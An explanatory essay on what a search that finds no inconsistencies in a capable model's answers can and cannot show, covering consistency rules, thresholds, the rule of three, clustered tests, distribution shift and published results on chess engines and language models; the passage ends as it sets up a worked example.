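# What an unsuccessful search for inconsistencies shows about a capable model's reliability

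## What is being searched for, and what counts as finding nothing?

Consistency testing is a way to find mistakes in a model when nobody can check its answers one at a time. A model here is a program that has learned its behaviour from data or practice, such as a language model or a modern chess engine. The tester asks the model several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Finding such answers shows that the model has made a mistake somewhere, but it is much less clear what to conclude about the model when the search finds none.

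The method is meant for tasks where nobody can check whether an answer is correct. When a chess engine plays better than every human, no human can say whether it judged a particular position correctly, though anyone can see whether it won the game. A forecast for 2028 cannot be checked until 2028. When a court jails a suspect, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended on bail. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They proposed testing for something weaker than correctness, which is whether a model's answers fit together under rules that a person can verify. They present this as a form of metamorphic testing, an older technique in which software engineers run a program on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be.

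### Consistency rules

A consistency rule links a relation among inputs, P, to a relation among answers, Q. The rule holds if inputs related by P always have *correct* answers related by Q, and a person must be able to see this without knowing what the correct answers are. A model f is then consistent with respect to the rule if, for all inputs,

P(x1, x2, ...) ⇒ Q(f(x1), f(x2), ...)

where f(x1) is the model's answer to x1.

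Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine of superhuman strength, gives each position a number between −1 (the player to move loses) and 1 (the player to move wins). Suppose x2 is the position x1 with the sides exchanged, so that White has Black's set-up and Black has White's. The player to move faces the same problem in the other colour, so the two evaluations should be equal. Here P is "x2 is the mirror image of x1", and Q is "the two evaluations are equal". For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues give the example of two questions: will women make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and will they make up half or less? The answer to exactly one of these will be yes, so the two probabilities must sum to one. Some rules are inequalities. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

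If a model's answers break a rule Q that the correct answers satisfy, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. The tester does not learn which, but for simple rules can work out a minimum size for the error. For example, a chess position and its mirror image have the same correct evaluation. If Leela rates the first at 0.6 and the second at −0.2, the two errors add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more.

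A violation shows a mistake only if the rule is true. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, accepting that they would find fewer errors so that every violation would be a real one. Even so, they used a language model to paraphrase questions, checked the paraphrases by hand, and conceded that they might have missed a few that a reader could take to describe a different event. A model could answer the original question and such a paraphrase differently without making a mistake.

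### How large a discrepancy counts

Real models rarely satisfy such equations exactly. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an election model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on another, a difference that doesn't justify discarding the model. Testers therefore set a threshold. A *violation* is a set of inputs on which the model's answers break a consistency rule by more than that threshold, and a *clean search* is one that ends without finding a violation.

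Whether a search finds any inconsistencies can depend entirely on the threshold for counting them. Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's evaluations of 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games with its evaluations of their mirror images. The two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases (about 1,600 positions) and by more than 0.25 in 0.01% (about 40). They never differed by more than 0.75, so a search with that threshold would have found nothing.

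For forecasts, the testers set the threshold for a "strong violation" at 0.2, so an event and its negation produced one if their probabilities summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had strong violations on 10.9% of 175 question pairs, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 52.6%. When the testers asked the identical question four times instead of four differently worded versions, chance variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

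Two of the three authors returned to the problem a year later with new colleagues and moved the line. A plain difference, Paleka and colleagues objected, treats the pair 0.5 and 0.6 like the pair 0.89 and 0.01, because each total misses one by 0.1, and yet an error of that size matters far more next to a forecast of 1%. They measure instead the profit that a trader could guarantee himself, whatever happens, by betting against the forecaster's probabilities. For an event with probability a and its negation with probability b, this comes to

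V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

The pair 0.5 and 0.6 gives a V of about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 gives about 0.057. A check fails when V reaches 0.01. That threshold matches a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency, though the 2024 paper acknowledges that some number had to be picked. A forecaster that answered 0.5 and 0.6 to every negation pair would have passed every negation check under the 2023 standard and failed every one under the 2024 standard. A report that a search found no inconsistencies is therefore of little use unless it gives the threshold.

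### Where the searcher looks

In *random testing*, the tester draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution, for instance by sampling positions from a database of master games. The *violation rate* is the share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution that produce a violation. This rate may differ between distributions, so a chess engine's rate on master games is a poor guide to its rate on positions with randomly placed pieces.

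In a *directed search*, also called an adversarial search, the searcher uses earlier results or the model's internals to choose where to look next. One complete run of such a search is a *campaign*. Fluri and colleagues tried both kinds of guidance. In chess, they used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly kept the boards on which Leela's evaluations disagreed most, swapped pieces between them, and made small random changes. It found more of the large violations than random sampling had. With a model that predicts human rights judgments, they used the model's internals to identify which fact of the case it weighted most heavily, then rephrased that fact.

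*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes software tests that seek failures from tests that seek confidence. A tester who wants to find failures should choose peculiar inputs, while one who wants to know how a program will do in daily use has to imitate that use, and may then seldom see a failure. Hamlet and Taylor criticize testers who hunt for failures with a modest number of clever inputs, find none, and declare the program reliable. They argue that this conclusion is false unless the tester runs orders of magnitude more tests than is usual.

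### What passing can and cannot establish

One violation proves that the model has given at least one wrong answer, but a search that finds none proves nothing, by logic alone, about the inputs that were not tried. Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he concluded that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications, about 18 million billion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

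The claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is a little too strong, as the software writer Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a small, finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves that it works, and for any function, tests establish that it works on the inputs tested. In the mirror experiment, Leela has no discrepancies above 0.75 on the 400,000 positions tested, but people want to know about the rest of chess.

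A clean search may serve as support for any of three claims about that remainder, and they are easy to run together.

The strongest claim is that *no violation exists*. It covers every input, including those nobody will ever submit, and Dijkstra argued that testing can never establish it.

A more modest claim is that *the violation rate is below some value*. This can be true even if there are many violations. A model with a violation rate of one in a million that answers ten million questions a day from the same distribution would produce about ten violations a day.

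One can also predict that *the next test will pass*. The probability that it will instead reveal a failure not yet found is the *residual risk*, which depends heavily on who sets the test. A low violation rate makes a pass likely if the test comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, but that rate may be irrelevant if the test comes from a more skilful searcher or an opponent with something to gain.

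If no violation exists, the rate is zero and every future test passes, but neither of these proves that no violation exists. Dijkstra remarks that his multiplier would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its whole working life, so a faulty circuit might well never produce a wrong product. Hamlet drew this distinction in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (1985), where he offered his calculation as a theory of correctness and contrasted it with predictions of future behaviour that rest on sampling the program's expected use.

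### The sceptical and the graded reading

Sceptics hold that a clean search gives no reason to believe there are no violations. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, attributes the starkest version of this view to Hamlet and Taylor. He writes about fuzzing, in which a tool automatically generates program inputs and runs them in huge numbers to find security holes. On his account, they hold that however long the tool runs without finding a hole, nobody can report with any degree of confidence that none exists. Hamlet and Taylor's 1990 paper is milder. According to them, about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from ordinary use give 99% confidence that the program fails less than once in a million times. They are pessimistic about showing that a program has no defects, which would take so many more tests that nobody will ever run them. Fluri and colleagues similarly warn, under the heading "False negatives",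 that finding nothing does not mean there are no bugs, and that nobody should place absolute trust in a future model because it passes simple checks.

None of these authors says that a clean search should leave opinion exactly where it was. On the graded reading it should not: a null result is evidence in proportion to what the search could have revealed. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the elementary argument in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Let H be the hypothesis that a violation exists and E the event that the search finds one. The probability of H before the search is a weighted average of its probability after E and its probability after no E:

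P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

If finding a violation would raise the probability of H, failing to find one must lower it. The philosopher Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that the search would have found a violation of the stated kind if one existed. A clean result is certain if no violation exists and the rule is sound, and has probability 1 − d if a violation exists, so the ratio in favour of "no violation" is 1/(1 − d). If d is 0.9, the ratio is 10, and someone who began at even odds should now put the chance of a violation at about 9%. If d is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.05, and the same person should move from 50% to about 49%.

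On this account, Dijkstra's remark and the graded reading are compatible. Certainty requires d to equal 1, which for a black box means trying everything. Statisticians face the same problem when an experiment shows no effect. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that a non-significant result alone is not evidence of no effect, then lists tools that can provide such evidence, such as likelihood ratios. Some of these tools address only the absence of a *meaningful* effect. Like a consistency search with a threshold, they allow for effects too small to matter.

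In the philosophy of science, Brewer criticizes the graded reading in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* He describes a "Probabilistic View" on which missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when one would strongly expect to find that evidence if the hypothesis were true. He objects that geologists and others who study the deep past reason from missing evidence all the time, although they typically don't strongly expect to find it. He instead defends treating the absence as informative on pragmatic grounds, because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. Low expectations alone do not defeat the formula, which allows for weak evidence. They only bring the ratio 1/(1 − d) close to 1. A tester who has no idea what d is has a harder problem, because the ratio can then be anything from 1 upwards.

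## What does a clean run of random tests show?

Random testing is the easiest kind of search to analyse, because every test has the same chance of finding a violation. That chance is the violation rate, p. A single test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, two of them both pass with probability (1 − p)², and n of them all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a model produces a violation on one input in 1,000. A tester who tries 100 inputs will have a clean run about 90% of the time, so a clean run gives hardly any reason to doubt that rate. The chance of a clean run falls to 37% with 1,000 inputs and to less than 1% with 5,000, so a tester who finds no violations in 5,000 inputs has good grounds for thinking that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

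### The rule of three

To get a limit on the rate from a clean run, statisticians look for the highest p at which a run of that length would still come out clean 5% of the time. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact 95% upper bound. When n is large, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The approximation works even for small samples. After 20 clean tests, it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to surgeons' claims that their keyhole operations had no complications. No patient in the published series it collected lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel,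 but the upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

The 5% is a convention. A tester who allows only 1% gets a bound of about 4.6/n, which is where Hamlet and Taylor's figure of 4.6 million tests comes from.

The mirror experiment with Leela is a real example of a clean run, with no discrepancy above 0.75 in 400,000 positions. The upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.0000075, or one position in 134,000. That rate is low, but chess has a great many positions. At the bound, a billion positions of the same kind would contain about 7,500 violations, and in each of them at least one of Leela's two evaluations would be off by more than 0.375. Lowering the bound to one in a million would have taken about 3 million positions without a violation.

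If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and the rate does not necessarily have a 95% probability of lying below it, since that probability also depends on how plausible the various rates were beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a case from Smith's family to show what can go wrong. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out the chance that she was ill, the family needed to know how often the test gave false positives, but it had not yet given any.

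If they used the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-alarm rate, her chance of being ill was less than 2%, whereas the observed rate of zero implied that she was certainly ill. Their best estimate, which drew on the opinions of medical experts, was 1 false alarm in 14,000 tests, and this gave a chance of about 5%. The supposedly cautious bound had therefore understated the danger. For the same reason, nobody should use 1 in 134,000 as Leela's violation rate in a calculation. It is only the highest rate reasonably consistent with the clean run.

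### Telling one rate from another

A tester may already know that the violation rate is low and want to know whether it is low enough, or whether a new version of a model has half the old version's rate. The bound is little help if both candidate rates lie below it, but the likelihood ratio compares them directly.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works through this comparison for safety tests in which people try to make a language model produce harmful output. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, claims no novelty for it and traces it to the 1983 paper, so readers can check the results by hand. The results also apply to consistency tests if one counts violations instead of harmful outputs. The harm rates in the examples are assumptions, and the examples' results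 depend heavily on them.

Suppose a test set has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and the model fails on either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The probability that 520 independent tests find no failures is 0.999^520, about 59%, at the higher rate and 0.9995^520, about 77%, at the lower rate. Kaur puts the higher rate in the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which gives 0.77, and a ratio below 1 favours the lower rate. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the run should now give the higher rate a probability of 44%. The upper bound from the same run is 1 in 174, far above both rates.

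The same 520 tests are much more informative at higher rates. A clean run has a probability of about 0.5% if the true rate is 1%, and about 7% if the true rate is 0.5%. If the two rates were equally likely before the tests, a clean run makes the odds nearly 14 to 1 in favour of the lower one.

A clean run is stronger evidence against a given violation rate when the alternative is no violations at all than when it is half that rate. If violations occur at rate p, n random tests find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 41% for 520 tests and a rate of 1 in 1,000. A clean run of 520 tests therefore favours "no violations" over a rate of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 1.7, while it favours a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 1.3.

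On the chess data, 400,000 clean comparisons are 0.14 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 200,000, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. Between 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million the ratio is 0.82, so the run barely helps distinguish them. It does rule out a rate close to that of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, which Fluri and colleagues ran on the same positions. Stockfish's evaluations of a position and its mirror image differed by more than 0.75 in 0.2% of cases, about 800 positions. If Leela had the same rate, 400,000 comparisons would practically never come out clean. The two scales are not directly comparable, though, because Stockfish reports a certain win once winning is probable enough, while Leela reports one only for a forced checkmate. This inflates Stockfish's discrepancies.

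### When a single failure is weaker evidence than none

Kaur shows that whether a single failure counts for more than a clean run depends on how many failures the tester had reason to expect. The table compares a higher failure rate with half that rate, for 520 tests, and converts Kaur's figures from bits into ratios. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher.

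| Higher rate | Violations expected at that rate | Ratio after a clean run | Ratio after exactly one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

Doubling the violation rate doubles the chance that any one test finds a violation, so finding one multiplies the ratio by two. The other 519 tests passed, which favors the lower rate. When violations are very rare, these passes barely change the ratio, and it stays close to 2. When violations are common, the passes outweigh the single failure. For example, if a tester expected five violations at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, finding only one is evidence for the lower rate.

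For n tests, a clean run and a single violation are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, which for 520 tests is 0.00133, or 1 in 750. The clean run is stronger evidence than the violation above that rate and weaker below it. At twice that rate, 1 in 375, a single violation has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it favours neither rate. Above 1 in 375, it favours the lower rate.

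No number of clean tests can cancel a reproduced failure as proof that violations exist. Kaur's abstract describes the clean result, above the crossing rate, as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", but that phrase applies to the comparison of rates. Kaur separately discusses whether a model can produce a given harmful output at all. On that question, a reproduced failure is very strong evidence and a clean run is close to worthless. Kaur warns that mixing the two questions makes a failure in the 1-in-1,000 example look eighteen times as informative as a clean run, when the correct ratio, measured in bits, is 1.7.

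### How many tests a decision needs

Whether a ratio of 0.77 or 0.07 is good enough depends on what happens if the tester is wrong. Suppose that using a model with the higher rate would do L times as much damage as needlessly holding back a model with the lower rate. If the run is clean, using the model makes sense when

L × P(higher rate | clean run) ≤ P(lower rate | clean run)

Dividing through, the odds on the higher rate have to be no more than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The clean run therefore has to bring the ratio down to

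τ = 1 / (L × O)

and the number of tests that achieves this, when the lower rate is half the higher rate p, is

n = ln τ / ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]

or roughly −2 ln τ / p. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks an unsafe release a hundred times as costly as a delay and who starts from even odds. The ratio then has to reach 0.01. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, this takes 915 clean tests. It takes 9,204 if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

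The number of tests needed depends only logarithmically on the costs and the prior odds, so even large disagreements about them change it only moderately. In the middle case, a regulator who thinks the unsafe release is a thousand times as costly needs 13,806 tests instead of 9,204. One who begins at odds of nine to one on the lower rate needs 4,813. But making the rate ten times smaller multiplies the number of tests by ten. Two people who disagree only about how rare the dangerous violations are can therefore disagree about whether a given run was long enough.

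The eight published test suites that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 items. An unsafe model that fails at a rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, and seven of the suites are at least that large. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same standard requires about 3,000 tests, more than any of the suites contains. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a practical ceiling and calculates that, for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, no clean run within that ceiling can even halve the odds that the model has the higher rate.

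Consistency testers may be able to run more tests than that, because a program can compare two evaluations of a chess position without anyone judging whether an answer is harmful. Fluri and colleagues made 400,000 comparisons for several of their rules, and all their experiments with Leela together took 73.5 days of computing on a single graphics processor. With 400,000 tests, the rate below which a clean run cannot halve the odds falls to about 3.5 in a million. For language models, people may still have to check the paraphrases, so automation reduces the work less.

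### Tests that resemble one another

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes the tests are independent. Positions from one chess game share many pieces, and a tester who generates questions from templates may get dozens that differ only in a name or a number. If the model fails on one of these, it is more likely to fail on the others, so a hundred such tests provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

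Survey statisticians measure the loss by the *design effect*. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, following the statistician Leslie Kish, this is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of equal size it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ

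where m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ the correlation between results within a cluster. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

If the 400,000 chess positions came from 40,000 games, ten from each, and ρ was 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the sample would be equivalent to about 210,000 independent positions. The upper bound on the violation rate would rise from 1 in 134,000 to about 1 in 70,000. If positions from the same game always passed or failed together, ρ would be 1, the sample would be equivalent to 40,000 independent positions, and the bound would be about 1 in 13,000. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into these formulas gives only a rough answer, because the design effect corrects a variance and not the probability of a clean run. A better method is to use a model in which the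 violation rate itself varies from cluster to cluster. Under both methods, clustering weakens the evidence from a clean run.

Correlations in language-model tests can be far higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports a test of industrial maintenance recommendations, with about 45 questions generated from each rule in a set. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample of about 130 questions. At a score of 75%, accounting for the correlation increased the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. The test measured accuracy, but a consistency tester who generates thousands of question pairs from a few dozen templates should expect a similar loss.

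Repeating the same question helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, across 21 combinations of models and prompts. More repetitions would have added little, because the equivalent number of independent ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 2.

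How much a clean run shows depends on the correlation between *violations*, which may differ from the correlation between the underlying scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which the same 1,000 clustered rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for a question about the median, but about 621 for a question about the 95th percentile. A chess tester who sets the threshold at 0.75 therefore needs to know how strongly discrepancies above 0.75 cluster, but a clean run contains no such discrepancies to measure. The tester can assume a value, or measure the clustering at a lower threshold and hope that it is similar at 0.75.

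### Tests that do not resemble use

The upper bound also applies only to inputs from the distribution the tester sampled. For Leela, Fluri and colleagues sampled middle-game positions from master-level play. Each position had to come after move 15 and have at least ten pieces on the board, including more than five that were neither pawns nor kings. They left out openings and endgames because players have studied these heavily and partly solved them. This is a sensible way to choose interesting positions, but the figure of 1 in 134,000 therefore does not apply to an endgame with two rooks and a few pawns.

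Kaur explains that a clean run places no upper limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption that connects the test distribution to the distribution of users' inputs. If all the failures lie in one region of inputs that the tests almost never sample but that users constantly use, the test will come out clean and the model will fail in use nearly every time.

Even if the tests miss only a small share of positions, the overall violation rate could be far above the bound. Suppose that 99% of the positions people submit to Leela are like the ones tested and 1% are different. The clean run limits the violation rate among the 99% to about 1 in 134,000, but the rate among the rest could be as high as 100%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 100, and more tests on middle-game positions would not lower that figure.

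The result is still usable if the test covers everything that users submit but in the wrong proportions, provided the tester can defend a limit on how far off those proportions are. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. For Leela, that bound would be about 1 in 13,400. Hamlet and Taylor advise drawing the tests from ordinary use, which avoids the problem only if somebody knows what ordinary use will look like.

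Kaur also measured how far two well-known safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. Kaur concedes that this is less of a problem than it sounds, because the tests' designers wanted to imitate attackers and the users' questions are mostly innocent. The prompts might be close to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

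### What developers publish

To apply these calculations to someone else's clean run, a reader needs the number of tests, the number of failures, and some idea of how closely the tests are related. Kaur looked for these figures in nine public documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models, and found that the companies rarely give them. Only one result for a harm that either occurs or does not came with exact numbers of tests and failures. No result came with the information a reader would need about how the tests were related. Kaur calls the review preliminary. Its newest document dates from May 2025, so it does not cover what the companies have published since.

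Even exact counts can leave the important rate unknown. In the document for Claude 2, a language model from 2023, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur treats each prompt as one test and calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were bad. The rate that matters to users is the share of responses that are harmful, which can't be calculated from the published figures.

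## What if the remaining inconsistencies are expected to be very rare?

A tester learns less from a search that finds no inconsistencies if he expected that result. Suppose two models pass the same 10,000 tests. If the tester thought the first might well fail some of them, he should change his mind. If he was already almost sure the second would pass them all, he has learned very little about it, even if it is the better model. Testers tend to expect few violations from a capable model, so it matters how good their reasons for that expectation are.

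### Do more capable models commit fewer violations?

Chess allows a direct comparison, because a tester can make the same engine stronger by letting it search longer. Before Leela evaluates a position, it examines possible continuations, called nodes. Fluri and colleagues varied the number of nodes and checked whether Leela's evaluation stayed the same after it played its own recommended move. When the number of nodes rose from 400 to 3,200, the share of cases in which the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%, and the share with changes above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. Eight times as much search therefore cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The failures fell along a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If that line continued, cutting the failures to a tenth would take about 12 times as much search at the 0.25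 threshold and almost 80 times as much at 0.05.

The largest failures disappeared as Leela searched more nodes. With one node, 1.2% of evaluations changed by more than 0.75. With 400 nodes, 0.01% did, and with 1,600 or more, none did. A tester using the 0.75 threshold would have found violations in the weaker versions of Leela but none in the stronger ones.

Two engines of equal strength can still differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues compared a version of Stockfish that evaluates positions with a neural network to one that uses an older, cruder formula written by chess experts. They adjusted the number of nodes each version searched until it played about as well as Leela, which took 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. The formula version was more consistent. Its evaluations of mirror images differed by more than 0.75 in 0.03% of cases, compared with 0.2%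 for the network version. This advantage disappeared when they cut its search to 81,000 nodes, which they took as slight evidence that the longer search had produced the consistency.

For language models, the early evidence was mixed in a different way. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the simple rules but only slightly more consistent on the most complicated one, Bayes' rule. On negation, GPT-4 had about a fifth as many strong violations. On forecasts of quantities that can only move one way, such as the world record in the 100 metres, strong violations fell from 42% to 16%. On Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, they fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%.

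Current models show much the same pattern. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on a rule that takes some reasoning to satisfy. Suppose a newspaper makes a claim and the reader doesn't know whether the newspaper is careful or careless. The probability that the claim is true should be an average of its probability in each case, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

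Here X is the claim and z ranges over the possible kinds of newspaper. Potash gave the models records, such as a source's past accuracy, from which to judge the hidden fact. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence another.

When the records stated every number in an artificial problem, the models were almost perfectly coherent. They did worse when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim depended on several others. On those problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average gaps of 0.64 and 0.80 in log-odds, or 15 to 19 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Almost everywhere, the models passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities for and against a claim sum to one.

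By Potash's counts, GPT-6.1 Sol committed 2 violations in 130 comparisons and Claude Opus 5.5 committed 4, if a violation is a gap above 0.5 in log-odds (about 12 percentage points near 50%). The other five models committed between 16 and 32, with the most from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model from the same family as Opus. This is good evidence that stronger models can be much more coherent on a demanding rule, but the study is a single-author preprint, the sample is small, and some comparisons share an item. Potash also left out problems with answers near 0 or 1, where coherence is easy, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these rates.

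*OptimismBench* (2026) shows a wider gap between simple and difficult rules. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone, while Mistral Large did so 10% of the time. Yet all five models tested failed 28% to 33% of the "dose-response" checks, in which a probability should move steadily in one direction as a cause gets stronger. Opus failed these about as often (29.2%) as the smaller Haiku 4.5 (29.3%). The perfect scores on the simple rule also come from only 50 items, so a true violation rate of about 6% would be compatible with them even if the items were independent.

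Rarer violations are not necessarily smaller. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two models on statements and their negations: Jev, a specialised decision model, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, the sum for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, against 19.0% for Jev. But Qwen put both probabilities on the same side of 50% in 57 pairs, against 32 for Jev. The method of reading the answers made an even bigger difference. When the testers took Qwen's probabilities from the first token of its answer, the sum was off by more than 0.1 in 66.5% of pairs. A tester who expects a low rate based on someone else's measurement should check that they both read the model's answers the same way.

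### Results that point the other way

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that larger models satisfied some rules less often than smaller ones. They studied base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. A model that accepts "a Golden Retriever is a dog" should also accept "a Golden Retriever is a mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, satisfied such implications better than chance in 79.7% of examples. The 12-billion-parameter version did so in 45.2%. The Llama 3 and Qwen3 families showed the same decline. Agreement between statements and their negations stayed near 20% at every size.

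This is less alarming than it looks, partly because of how implications are scored. If a is the model's probability for the premise and b its probability for the conclusion, the score is 1 − a(1 − b), and random guessing scores 0.75 on average. A model that gives every premise a probability of 0 gets a perfect score, even with no knowledge of the subject. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the leading assistants, but it does show that consistency doesn't necessarily improve with size alone.

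Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of capable models are systematic or erratic. They asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. On a general-knowledge test, error-incoherence on easy questions was lower in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with the length of the models' reasoning, both in the Qwen3 models and in three leading models of 2025.

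Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter, so it can rise while the answers become steadier. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is scatter, and a larger model has 0.10, of which 0.05 is scatter. The larger model's answers scatter half as much, but its error-incoherence is twice as high, at 50% rather than 25%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of zero. The finding is therefore compatible with a falling violation rate, but it suggests that a capable model's remaining mistakes on hard questions will often be erratic.

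The two studies seem to conflict on the length of reasoning, but they measured different things. Potash compared a model's answers to different but related questions, while Hägele and colleagues compared its answers to the same question with each other and with the truth. Potash found no general link between reasoning length and coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, the third, DeepSeek V4-Pro, used 16,900, and three less coherent models used 4,400 to 7,200. When Potash reworded the same question, longer reasoning was not associated with larger or smaller gaps between the answers.

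*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that two years of growing capability brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Its measure of reliability covers whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, copes with rewording and faults, and has confidence that matches its success. Reliability in this sense is broader than obeying consistency rules, but the finding is another reason not to infer consistency from capability.

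These results justify expecting a leading language model to violate simple rules rarely, but they give much less reason to expect the same for rules that require a chain of inference. None of the samples of language-model answers is large enough to show a rate near one in a million, so any claim of such a rate is an extrapolation.

### The same clean search on two models

Suppose a tester thinks the weaker of two models has a violation rate between one in a billion and one in ten, and the stronger has a rate between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Within each range, he considers every factor of ten equally likely (a *log-uniform* prior). Both models then pass 10,000 independent tests.

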